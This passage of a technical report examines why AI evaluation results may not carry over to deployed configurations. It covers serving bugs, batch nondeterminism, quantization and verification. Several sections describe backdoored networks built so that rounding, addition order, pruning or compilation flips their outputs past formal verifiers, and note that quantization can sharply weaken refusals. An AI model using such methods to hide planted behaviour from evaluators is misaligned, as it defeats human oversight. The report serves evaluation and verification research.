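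The first fault began on August 5. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens of text, and its routing software sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, where the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

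The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on August 25. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

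The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude computes a probability for every token, and the software then picks one at random from the most probable. The TPU software found those quickly with an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made the search return completely wrong results and omit the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

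An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. Claude computed the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler ran some operations at 32 bits to save time, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. The engineers added the workaround in response. On August 26, 2025, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty search.

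The bug was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the results changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. They confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found user complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice dated September 9, listed only two faults, and the company was still linking the token-selection bug to Opus 3 three days later.

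### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and deploys it to a small group first. Its evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting. The company says this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token need not produce a wrong final answer. It adds that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and that the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

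A benchmark can reveal little about a fault this rare. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, or four in total. About three of those would have been right, so the score drops by about 0.6 points, which is less than its standard error of about 1.8 points. Even that small drop would appear only if the test requests passed through the same routing software as everyone else's, since otherwise they would never reach the wrong servers.

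Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Similar faults since

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes but no single large one. Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in the code that restricts the model's choice of tokens also made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

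Users of GLM-5, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), reported garbled and repetitive text in long programming tasks, but engineers could not reproduce it on an ordinary test system. According to an unsigned news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the errors appeared only when the engineers simulated heavy traffic, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was a timing error that let the system reuse cache memory too early. An evaluator who sent one request at a time to a private copy of the model would never have seen these faults.

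*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later decline at Anthropic, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the product, none of which involved the weights or the software that runs them. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to be brief. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

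### Why other people's requests matter

A model can answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next even when all the software works as intended and the temperature is 0, which in theory should prevent any variation. In a busy service, the batch size keeps changing, and the order of additions changes with it. Many engineers instead blamed the GPU's cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this explanation is mostly wrong. The company ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

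In a large batch, there is enough work to give each core whole sums to compute. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial results. Suppose that a chip has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and keeps only three significant digits:

one core: ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1000

two cores: (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1010

For example, if a chip rounds each result to three significant digits, the sum 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1012, can come out differently depending on how many cores share the work. One core adds the 4s one at a time and gets 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. With two cores, the second core first adds two of the 4s to make 8, and the final sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The result depends on how much work shares the chip, which a user can neither see nor control, and not on the words in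 other people's requests.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batch size changes a token. The study ran five models with 1 to 14 billion weights in batches of different sizes, and counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of these tokens changed. If the rate were 0.5% and the changes were spread evenly, an answer of about 140 tokens would have a 50% chance of containing one. In the four ordinary chat models, the replacement token was always among the three most probable,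 which supports the view that batching mainly decides near-ties.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two sets of answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely matched again for long.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order, no matter how many other requests share the chip. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three operations: matrix multiplication, attention (in which the model looks back at earlier tokens) and a step that rescales values between layers. The simplest solution for matrix multiplication is to divide the work the same way for every batch size. Attention is harder because the sums grow with the length of the text, and the chip has to split them to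 stay fast. The company fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular serving program, adopted the method the same month. vLLM now offers it as an option. The kernels remove only the effect of batching, so a different GPU or software version can still give different results.

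Batch-invariant kernels make a model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, Qwen3 8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM's standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests at once. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

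Some methods reduce the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and checking their output. Gond and colleagues recompute every token in a fixed way and go back if the result differs. Chu and colleagues recompute only when the top two candidates for the next token have similar scores. The table shows how much longer generation took with each method in batches of eight. For Chu and colleagues' method, it uses a setting strict enough to make every answer in their tests repeatable.

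| Model | Tokens changed by batching (mathematics problems) | Extra time, checking every token | Extra time, checking close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.36% | 70% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48% | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.47% | 48% | 24% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.16% | 72% | 85% |

Checking only close calls saves a lot of time for some models, but it saved almost none for Qwen 2.5 7B and was slower than checking everything for the distilled model, which has many more close calls. Given this overhead, few hosts are likely to make every answer repeatable. An evaluator who turns on batch-invariant kernels gets results that others can reproduce on the same system, but most users will not encounter that configuration.

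### One model on nineteen services

Hosts that offer the same model can differ by far more than batching would explain. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. The paper's abstract gives 12.5 points, which does not match its detailed results. On a programming test, the range was 80.5% to 86.2%.

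AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three problems, and a single attempt could vary that much by chance. The pattern across services is better evidence. Six services sold a version labeled as 8-bit or as a faster variant, and these scored 9 points lower on average than the 13 labeled as 16-bit. That is nearly the whole 9.5-point gap, so services with the same kind of label must have scored almost alike. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to quantization, which is plausible. But OpenAI released the model with most of its weights already at 4 bits, so it is unclear what the labels refer to, and another setting may be responsible.

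Some of these differences result from careful engineering. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes serving GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights to read the prompt and 4-bit weights to write the answer, because each is faster at its task. Every reply therefore comes from two versions of the model. In Cloudflare's tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the two versions' scores differed by at most about 0.8 points. Cloudflare lists no test of refusals, although Kadadekar's work on quantization found that some compressed models refused far less often while their text scores held up. Gao and colleagues' software can test whether refusals differ between services, but their published results cover only quality, speed, price and energy.

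### How often refusals change

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) directly measured how batching affects refusals. In the first experiment, three models with 1 to 3 billion weights received the same prompts in batches of different sizes, at a temperature of 0. An automatic scorer gave each answer a label, such as refusal or compliance. The label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and in 0.14% on ordinary exam questions.

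Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers to safety prompts and judged that only 17 showed a change in behavior. In many of the others, the model had refused both times but in different words. Correcting for this lowers the rate of changes on safety prompts to about 0.16%, or one comparison in 600, which is close to the uncorrected rate for exam questions. The correction relies on a single reviewer's judgment.

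To test the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the scorer had already recorded a change. With vLLM's standard kernels, the label changed again in 22 of them, all on safety prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, every label and the wording of every answer stayed the same. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes. The rate of 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often users would see a change, because Kadadekar chose only cases that had already changed once.

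An extension to 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%, without manual correction. Safety labels changed about as often as exam labels, at a ratio of 0.94. Among the safety changes with a clear direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. Another experiment kept the batch size at eight and varied which requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, although it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes it recorded, 28 were toward unsafe answers, but Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had run together. These results do not support a general claim that batching makes models less safe.

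For small models, batching seems to affect safety about as rarely as it affects quality. In a test with 400 harmful requests, a rate of 0.16% would change less than one answer. Someone could resend a borderline request in the hope of a favorable batch, but most chat services pick tokens partly at random, which probably varies the answers more than batching does. Kadadekar recommends testing quantization first because its effect is much larger. There is no comparable measurement for the largest models.

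Less is known about the safety effects of software faults, which could be more serious. Rounding differences can reverse only close decisions, but a bug that drops the most probable token can change the output even when the model strongly favors that token. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97%, dropping it leaves only the tokens that share the other 3%, and some of them may lead to compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai said their faults caused wrong characters, bad code and poor answers. None published refusal rates from the affected servers, so it is unknown whether the faults also weakened refusals.

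## What a test or proof at one configuration establishes

An evaluator's result describes the weights and environment tested, *f*(*w*, *e*) in the earlier notation, but most users run a different configuration. Testing more prompts makes the result more reliable, and for some small networks a mathematical proof can replace sampling. Both the test result and the proof still depend on details of the configuration.

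### No failures in 300 prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection, and the model refuses them all. The model may still fail on some share *p* of the collection. The probability that 300 random requests all miss those failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The largest *p* that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time follows from

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

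If a model passes all 300 prompts drawn at random from a large collection, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of the collection. For other sample sizes with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. A failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures per million similar requests.

This bound applies only to requests like those in the collection. If a planted behavior needs a secret phrase that none of the requests contains, the failure rate on the collection may be zero, while someone who knows the phrase can trigger the behavior every time. The bound also requires the requests to be drawn independently, so 300 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

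Now suppose the evaluator repeats the test in 20 configurations and again finds no failures. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the evaluator can allow each bound a risk of only 0.25%:

*p* = 1 − 0.0025^(1/300) ≈ 1.98%.

The evaluator can then state that the failure rate is below 2% in all 20 configurations at once. This bound holds even if every configuration is tested on the same 300 prompts. Restoring a 1% bound would take about 600 prompts per configuration.

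None of this covers a twenty-first configuration. Let *d* be the share of prompts on which the model fails in the new configuration but not in a tested one. Then

failure rate in the new configuration ≤ *p* + *d*.

Extending the result requires an assumption about *d*, and the original test gives no information about it. In Kadadekar's experiments with small models, a different batch size changed refusal behavior in about 0.16% of comparisons, so *d* was tiny. But quantizing Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by 68 percentage points, which means *d* was at least 68%.

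If the evaluator instead assumes that the 20 configurations are a random sample of those in use, 20 clean results show with 95% confidence that at most 14% of the configurations in use would fail the same test. An evaluator who picks the configurations by hand cannot make this claim.

### Proofs that cover every input

Testing a sample of inputs can always miss some failures. Neural network verification is meant to rule them out by proving that a property holds for every input in a given range. The property is usually robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a chosen one. There are far too many such images to test individually.

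A common verification method calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3*a* − 2*b*, where pixel *a* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6 and pixel *b* from 0.3 to 0.4. The smallest possible lead is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the correct class wins for every combination. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier avoids this by searching until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which takes much longer. A verifier of either kind is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe.

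Most verifiers analyze the network as if computers did not round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat a complete verifier called MIPVerify. They trained one small network to classify handwritten digits and another to classify photographs. For each test, they darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, which meant that for some image within the permitted distance, the network scored the correct class barely above another. They used the verifier to find that image, then made tiny random changes to its pixels until rounding errors caused the network to misclassify it.

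Researchers searched for images that a running network misclassified although a verifier had ruled this out. They tried this on 64 images with five routines for the same operation, some on a CPU and some on a GPU, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The search succeeded for 32 of the 64 images with a fast GPU routine that has larger rounding errors, but for only 8 with a plainer GPU routine. The weights and the proof were the same in both cases, so how far the proof could be trusted depended on the routine.

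This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier, which certified none of the darkened digits because its wide ranges left some room for error. Jia and Rinard succeeded against CROWN by designing the network themselves. In exact arithmetic, one neuron in their network always stays just below the threshold for switching on and changing the label. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors switched the neuron on with all five routines.

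### Proofs and the order of additions

Some verifiers widen their ranges to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues proved that this can still fail, because the widened range is certain to contain the exact answer but may not contain the number that the deployed network computes. Consider a chip that keeps three significant digits:

4 + 4 + 2 + 1000 − 1000 = 10

1000 + 4 + 4 + 2 − 1000 = 0

In the first line, every intermediate result fits in three digits, so a verifier that adds in this order gets exactly 10 and does not widen the range. In the second line, the chip rounds back to 1000 after each small addition and ends with 0. A proof that assumes the first order does not cover a chip that adds in the second order.

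Szász and colleagues tested real verifiers by adding a few neurons to a digit classifier. These neurons compute a sum whose value depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and that value switches the classifier between right and wrong labels. The table shows the accuracy of one such network. Flux is a machine learning library for the programming language Julia.

| Software and chip | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
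|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The group then tried eight verifiers on the backdoored networks. All eight detected the problem in the network above, but they all missed two other backdoors, one that depends on whether the classifier runs at 32 or 64 bits and one based on a harder sum. Missing the second matters less in practice, because its wrong labels did not appear in any of the eight environments in the table.

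If a verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the deployed network, the ranges it computes are valid again. The proof then covers only that configuration, which may change from one request to the next if the host's batch size varies.

### A proof that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, developed a faster kind of proof that does cover rounding in the running network. The usual version certifies an image if

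lead > *L* × *ε*,

where *ε* is the distance to cover and *L* is the most that the lead can change per unit of distance. Murray adds a term *E*, which bounds the effect of rounding everywhere within that distance:

lead > *L* × *ε* + *E*.

Without *E*, even a certifier with formally verified code can be wrong. On ordinary models running at 32 bits, Murray found errors only at distances of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. At 16 bits, errors appeared at distances of up to about 0.009, still well below the standard distances of 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added large constants to the 32-bit models that would cancel out in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy barely changed, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard distance were false. For a photograph classifier, 7.9% of certificates were false. These figures are minimums, because the search for counterexamples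 could have missed some.

With *E* included, the method rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. At 32 bits, including *E* lowered the share of inputs certified by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points for five of the six main models. For the photograph classifier, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run raised it to 33.0%.

At 16 bits, the method certified nothing. *E* grows with the number of terms in each sum, and the photograph classifier's first layer adds 3,072 products, too many for a useful bound at that precision. Large language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer and also have sums with thousands of terms. Murray's theory covers only simple layered networks, so a comparable proof for a chatbot is a long way off.

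### More bits are not always safer

Quantized networks that compute only with integers get the same sums in any order, as long as the sums don't overflow. But a proof that a network is robust at one number of bits does not carry over to another. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that robustness can disappear and return as the number of bits rises.

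A weight's rounded value can fall and then rise again as bits are added. A weight of 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit (one binary digit after the point), 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A toy model that refuses a request whenever this weight is above 0.3 would therefore refuse with one bit, comply with two and refuse again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network with the same pattern. It is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. Proving that a coarser and a finer version of a model are both safe therefore doesn't prove that a version in between is safe.

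For a digit classifier with 890 neurons, quantized to 6 to 10 bits, verifying the unquantized network sometimes led to wrong conclusions about the quantized versions, more often at fewer bits. The classifier also needed more bits to stay acceptably robust than its accuracy suggested, much as text quality was a poor guide to refusals in compressed chat models.

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports similarly erratic results for two small networks and suggests that the affected properties were already close to failing. If so, large safety margins would make the results more regular.

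Checking each version separately is slow. Giacobbe and colleagues' tool took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes to find an attack on their small classifier. Later methods are much faster, but *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

### Guarantees for nearby weights

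Another kind of proof keeps the input fixed and covers a range of weights. This better fits the situation of someone who evaluates a released checkpoint before others transform it. Dardini and colleagues' proposition about models with a shared quantized form rules out a guarantee for all models, but a particular model may still make some decisions that no small change to its weights can reverse.

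Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change that can reverse a decision. For one input and one layer, their formula reduces to

smallest change = |*s*| / |*z*|,

where *z* is the input to the layer and *s* is the shift in the layer's output that would produce the new decision. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares across all weights.

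The toy model from the start of the report has weights of 0.34 and 0.33 and refuses when their sum is above 0.62. Each weight multiplies an input of 1, so |*z*| is √2, and the output has to fall by 0.05 to cancel the refusal. The smallest change that does this has size 0.05/√2, or about 0.035, and lowers each weight by 0.025. No smaller change can cancel the refusal, whatever produces it. Rounding to levels 0.1 apart changed the weights by 0.04 and 0.03, a total size of 0.05, which was large enough to cancel it.

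The exact formula holds only for one layer at a time, and only if the later layers are invertible near the input, which is often untrue of modern networks. Evans and Tanner therefore also give a rougher bound for changes to any number of layers. A change can reverse a decision only if

lead ≤ √2 × *L* × size of the change,

where *L* now measures how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights.

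This bound was applied to an image classifier with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the correct class led by 2.55 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Largest loss of lead that the bound allows | Actual lead after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 |

For this image, the bound guarantees that pruning up to 10% of the weights cannot change the label, and the label changed at 17%. The bound is looser than these two percentages make it look, because pruning starts with the smallest weights and removing the first 10% hardly changes the model. At 16%, the bound allows the lead to fall by 57.77, about 44 times the actual drop.

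Even the 10% figure is not fully proved. Evans and Tanner estimated *L* at the original weights, but the theorem requires a value that holds all the way from those weights to the pruned ones. A guarantee against the backdoor would also have to cover every image an attacker might use.

Evans and Tanner examined low-rank compression in a language model, Microsoft's Phi-2. This method replaces a large weight matrix with a simpler one that takes less storage. Rank measures how complex a matrix is, and the matrices they compressed have a full rank of 2,560. On the samples they considered, the bound suggested that the output would not change down to a rank of about 2,100. An approximate version of the exact formula suggested about 1,900, but they describe this version as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

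Quantization is harder to cover because it changes almost every weight. If rounding moves each weight of a 7-billion-weight model by 0.001, the total size of the change is 0.001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 84. If the preferred token leads by 2, the bound rules out a reversal only if *L* is below 0.017. For the small image classifier, *L* was about 564. The two models are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the bound is unlikely to rule out a reversal after 4-bit rounding of a large model. A long answer would also need a separate guarantee for every token.

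### Testing with random changes to the weights

An evaluator can also add random noise to the weights, as Gloaguen and colleagues suggested. If refusals disappear or advertisements appear, the original behavior depended on the weights staying almost exactly the same, and ordinary compression might change it too. The evaluator doesn't need to know the trigger if the planted behavior appears on ordinary prompts.

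If random noise in the weights doesn't change the model's behavior, the evaluator has learned much less than if it does. Evans and Tanner's result helps explain why. The smallest weight change that reverses a given decision lies in a single direction. A random change to *k* weights spreads over all the directions in which they can move, so only about 1/√*k* of its size falls along any particular one. In a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, √*k* is 4,096, so random noise would have to be roughly 4,000 times as large as the smallest harmful change to push the model equally far in the harmful direction. Pruning or merging can move the weights equally far in that direction with a much smaller total change, especially if an attacker has arranged the weights for it.

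The sampling calculation applies here as well. If 300 random disturbances to the weights cause no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such disturbances would. This bound does not cover GPTQ or the removal of the smallest weights, because neither changes the weights at random. A model that Zhan and colleagues prepared only for pruning showed no sign of its planted behavior after 4-bit rounding, which disturbs the weights much as noise does.

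Adding random noise to the weights is a fairer test for behaviors that arise by accident, since nobody has arranged the weights to pass it. Passing is still limited evidence. In Kadadekar's tests, two 4-bit methods weakened refusals far more than a third did, so the pattern of the rounding errors may matter as well as their size.

### Comparing a compressed model with its original

Because these methods can rarely show in advance that a transformation is safe, someone has to test the transformed model itself. Developers often compare its benchmark score with the original's and call a small difference negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines how much evidence that claim needs.

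Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion weights. The median difference in score was 2.2 percentage points, but the median churn, the share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models had answered different sets of questions correctly.

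Finding no significant difference does not establish that two models are equivalent, because a small test would miss most differences. Singh's method starts from a margin *m*, the largest difference that the tester is willing to ignore, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The number of questions needed depends on the churn *c*:

*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)².

With a churn of 12%, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions and a margin of 1 point requires 7,420. These sample sizes give two truly equal models about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh intends, because the test has to rule out a large difference in both directions. An 80% chance requires about 39% more questions, or roughly 2,570 for the 2-point margin.

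The same method applies to refusals. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, quantization removed eight refusals and added seven, a churn of 15%. At that rate, Singh's formula requires about 2,300 requests for a margin of 2 points, whereas several of the refusal studies described above used 300 to 400. The test covers only the net difference, so Singh recommends reporting churn as well.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the sources had set a margin in advance, and none released the individual answers an outsider would need to check the claim. Five gave too little information for Singh to assess. By Singh's formula, ten of the other eleven used enough questions for a 2-point margin, so missing information was a more common problem than small tests.

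The choice of calibration data can also change which quantization method scores higher. Singh quantized four models with both GPTQ and AWQ, calibrating each on five samples from the same collection of text, and tested them on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. Calibration data therefore affected ordinary accuracy in models that nobody had tampered with, as well as the planted behavior that Zhan and colleagues studied.

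The test harness, the program that presents the questions and scores the answers, also adds variation. Singh changed its settings in five ways while keeping a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model unchanged at 16 bits. The changes moved answers between right and wrong 0.84 to 1.59 times as often as quantizing the model did on average. Changing how the harness finds the final answer in the model's text raised the score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was the same. The experiment was exploratory and used one small model with at most 400 questions per benchmark, so the ratios may differ elsewhere. But it shows that a comparison can mislead if the two models were not scored with the same settings.

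### A guarantee that fails when the settings change

Conformal prediction gives a language model's answers a statistical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, the user gets a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers to find a probability cutoff. If the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 on 90% of those questions, the set for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

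The cutoff depends on the configuration. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, and the set includes both because both are above the cutoff. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06. The right answer now falls below the old cutoff, although the weights and the question are the same.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect in eight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using 12 configurations (three number formats at four temperatures). On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, they ran the models at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets contained it 90.2% of the time when they had set the cutoff in that same configuration.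 With cutoffs from the other 11 configurations, the average was 63.9%, and with the worst cutoff for each model it was 50.8%.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. On a dataset of commands for mobile phones, the average stayed within a few points of 90%.

Temperature probably caused most of the loss on MMLU-Pro. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization is enough to break the guarantee, but their main experiments do not separate the two. Even when they ran the models at a fixed temperature, the cutoffs came from configurations with other temperatures. Averaging over all three number formats instead of using only the 4-bit one barely changed the result, which was 64.8%.

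One remedy is to find a cutoff for every configuration that might be used and apply the most permissive one. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the guarantee then holds in each of those configurations, provided the new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs. In their tests, this restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases. It also makes the sets larger and therefore less informative, and the guarantee no longer holds if the host switches to a format for which no cutoff was found.

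## How aviation, medical and EU rules treat a changed model

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices face the same problem as AI evaluators, because a company may test a model in one form and run it in another. For example, a developer might test and publish a model at 16 bits, a volunteer might round it to 4 bits and upload the file, and a company might build that file into a product. If the product is an aircraft system or a medical device, the company has to test the 4-bit version, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models may not require anyone to test it.

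### Two models to verify in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but it describes the evidence EASA is likely to want before it approves a system. EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on the aircraft's computer or in a control center, and expects companies to verify both.

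The company measures the trained model's performance on a test set and checks that the model meets its requirements. It also tests how the model performs with sensor noise and in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. After converting the model for the target computer, the company must meet a second list of objectives.

| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify every transformation after training, including the tools and hardware it needs, and check its effect on the model's behavior |
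| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the properties the model is supposed to keep |
| IMP-07 | Assess how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Test the inference model's performance, stability and robustness |
| IMP-11 | Check the model against its requirements on the target computer and connected to its sensors |

The company can skip IMP-07 if it does all the verification on the target computer. EASA allows a change of number format at this stage only if the model's behavior stays within tolerances the company set beforehand. Otherwise the company has to move the change back to the learning stage and verify it there as part of the trained model.

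If a company moves an approved model to a new platform, such as a different chip, it can reuse most of its evidence about training, but all the objectives in the table apply again. By this standard, Anthropic would have to verify Claude separately on each of the three kinds of chip it runs on. EASA says that its existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of GPUs, such as operations whose timing can vary, and that GPUs will need their own guidance.

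EASA's suggested test methods could miss planted behaviors. For the trained model, EASA recommends adversarial tests, which look for inputs designed to make the model fail. For the inference model, it recommends testing edge cases and inputs from outside the expected range, but does not mention adversarial tests. A company that followed these suggestions would therefore run adversarial tests only on the trained model, where a backdoor activated by compilation is still inactive.

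The company applying for approval has to test the 4-bit file, not the volunteer who uploaded it. The file would probably fall into EASA's category for ready-made models that still need to be transformed for the target computer. The company could rely on the supplier's documents for some training objectives if they were good enough, but a volunteer's upload is unlikely to include such documents. The company would have to test the file's performance and robustness itself, then meet every objective in the table.

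EASA does not say whether the "trained model" would be the 16-bit original or the 4-bit file. IMP-04 covers any transformation after training, which seems to include the volunteer's rounding, but the paper does not discuss changes that somebody else made before the company received the model. The company has to test the 4-bit version in any case, so this matters less.

### How far the inference model may deviate

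Engineers call the goal of this second round of checks semantics preservation. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes it as the main goal for implementation in a planned aviation standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research center ONERA turned the idea into a test in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

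By their definition, an implementation preserves a model's semantics if it follows the model's formal description and still passes every accuracy requirement that the trained model passed. It need not produce identical numbers. Let *f* be the correct answer, *f*₁ the trained model's answer and *f*₂ the inference model's. Let *M* be a measure of error and *R* the largest error allowed. The engineer looks for a reserve *g* and a margin *ε* such that

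if *M*(*f*, *f*₁) ≤ *R* − *g* and |*f*₁ − *f*₂| ≤ *ε* on every test input, then *M*(*f*, *f*₂) ≤ *R*.

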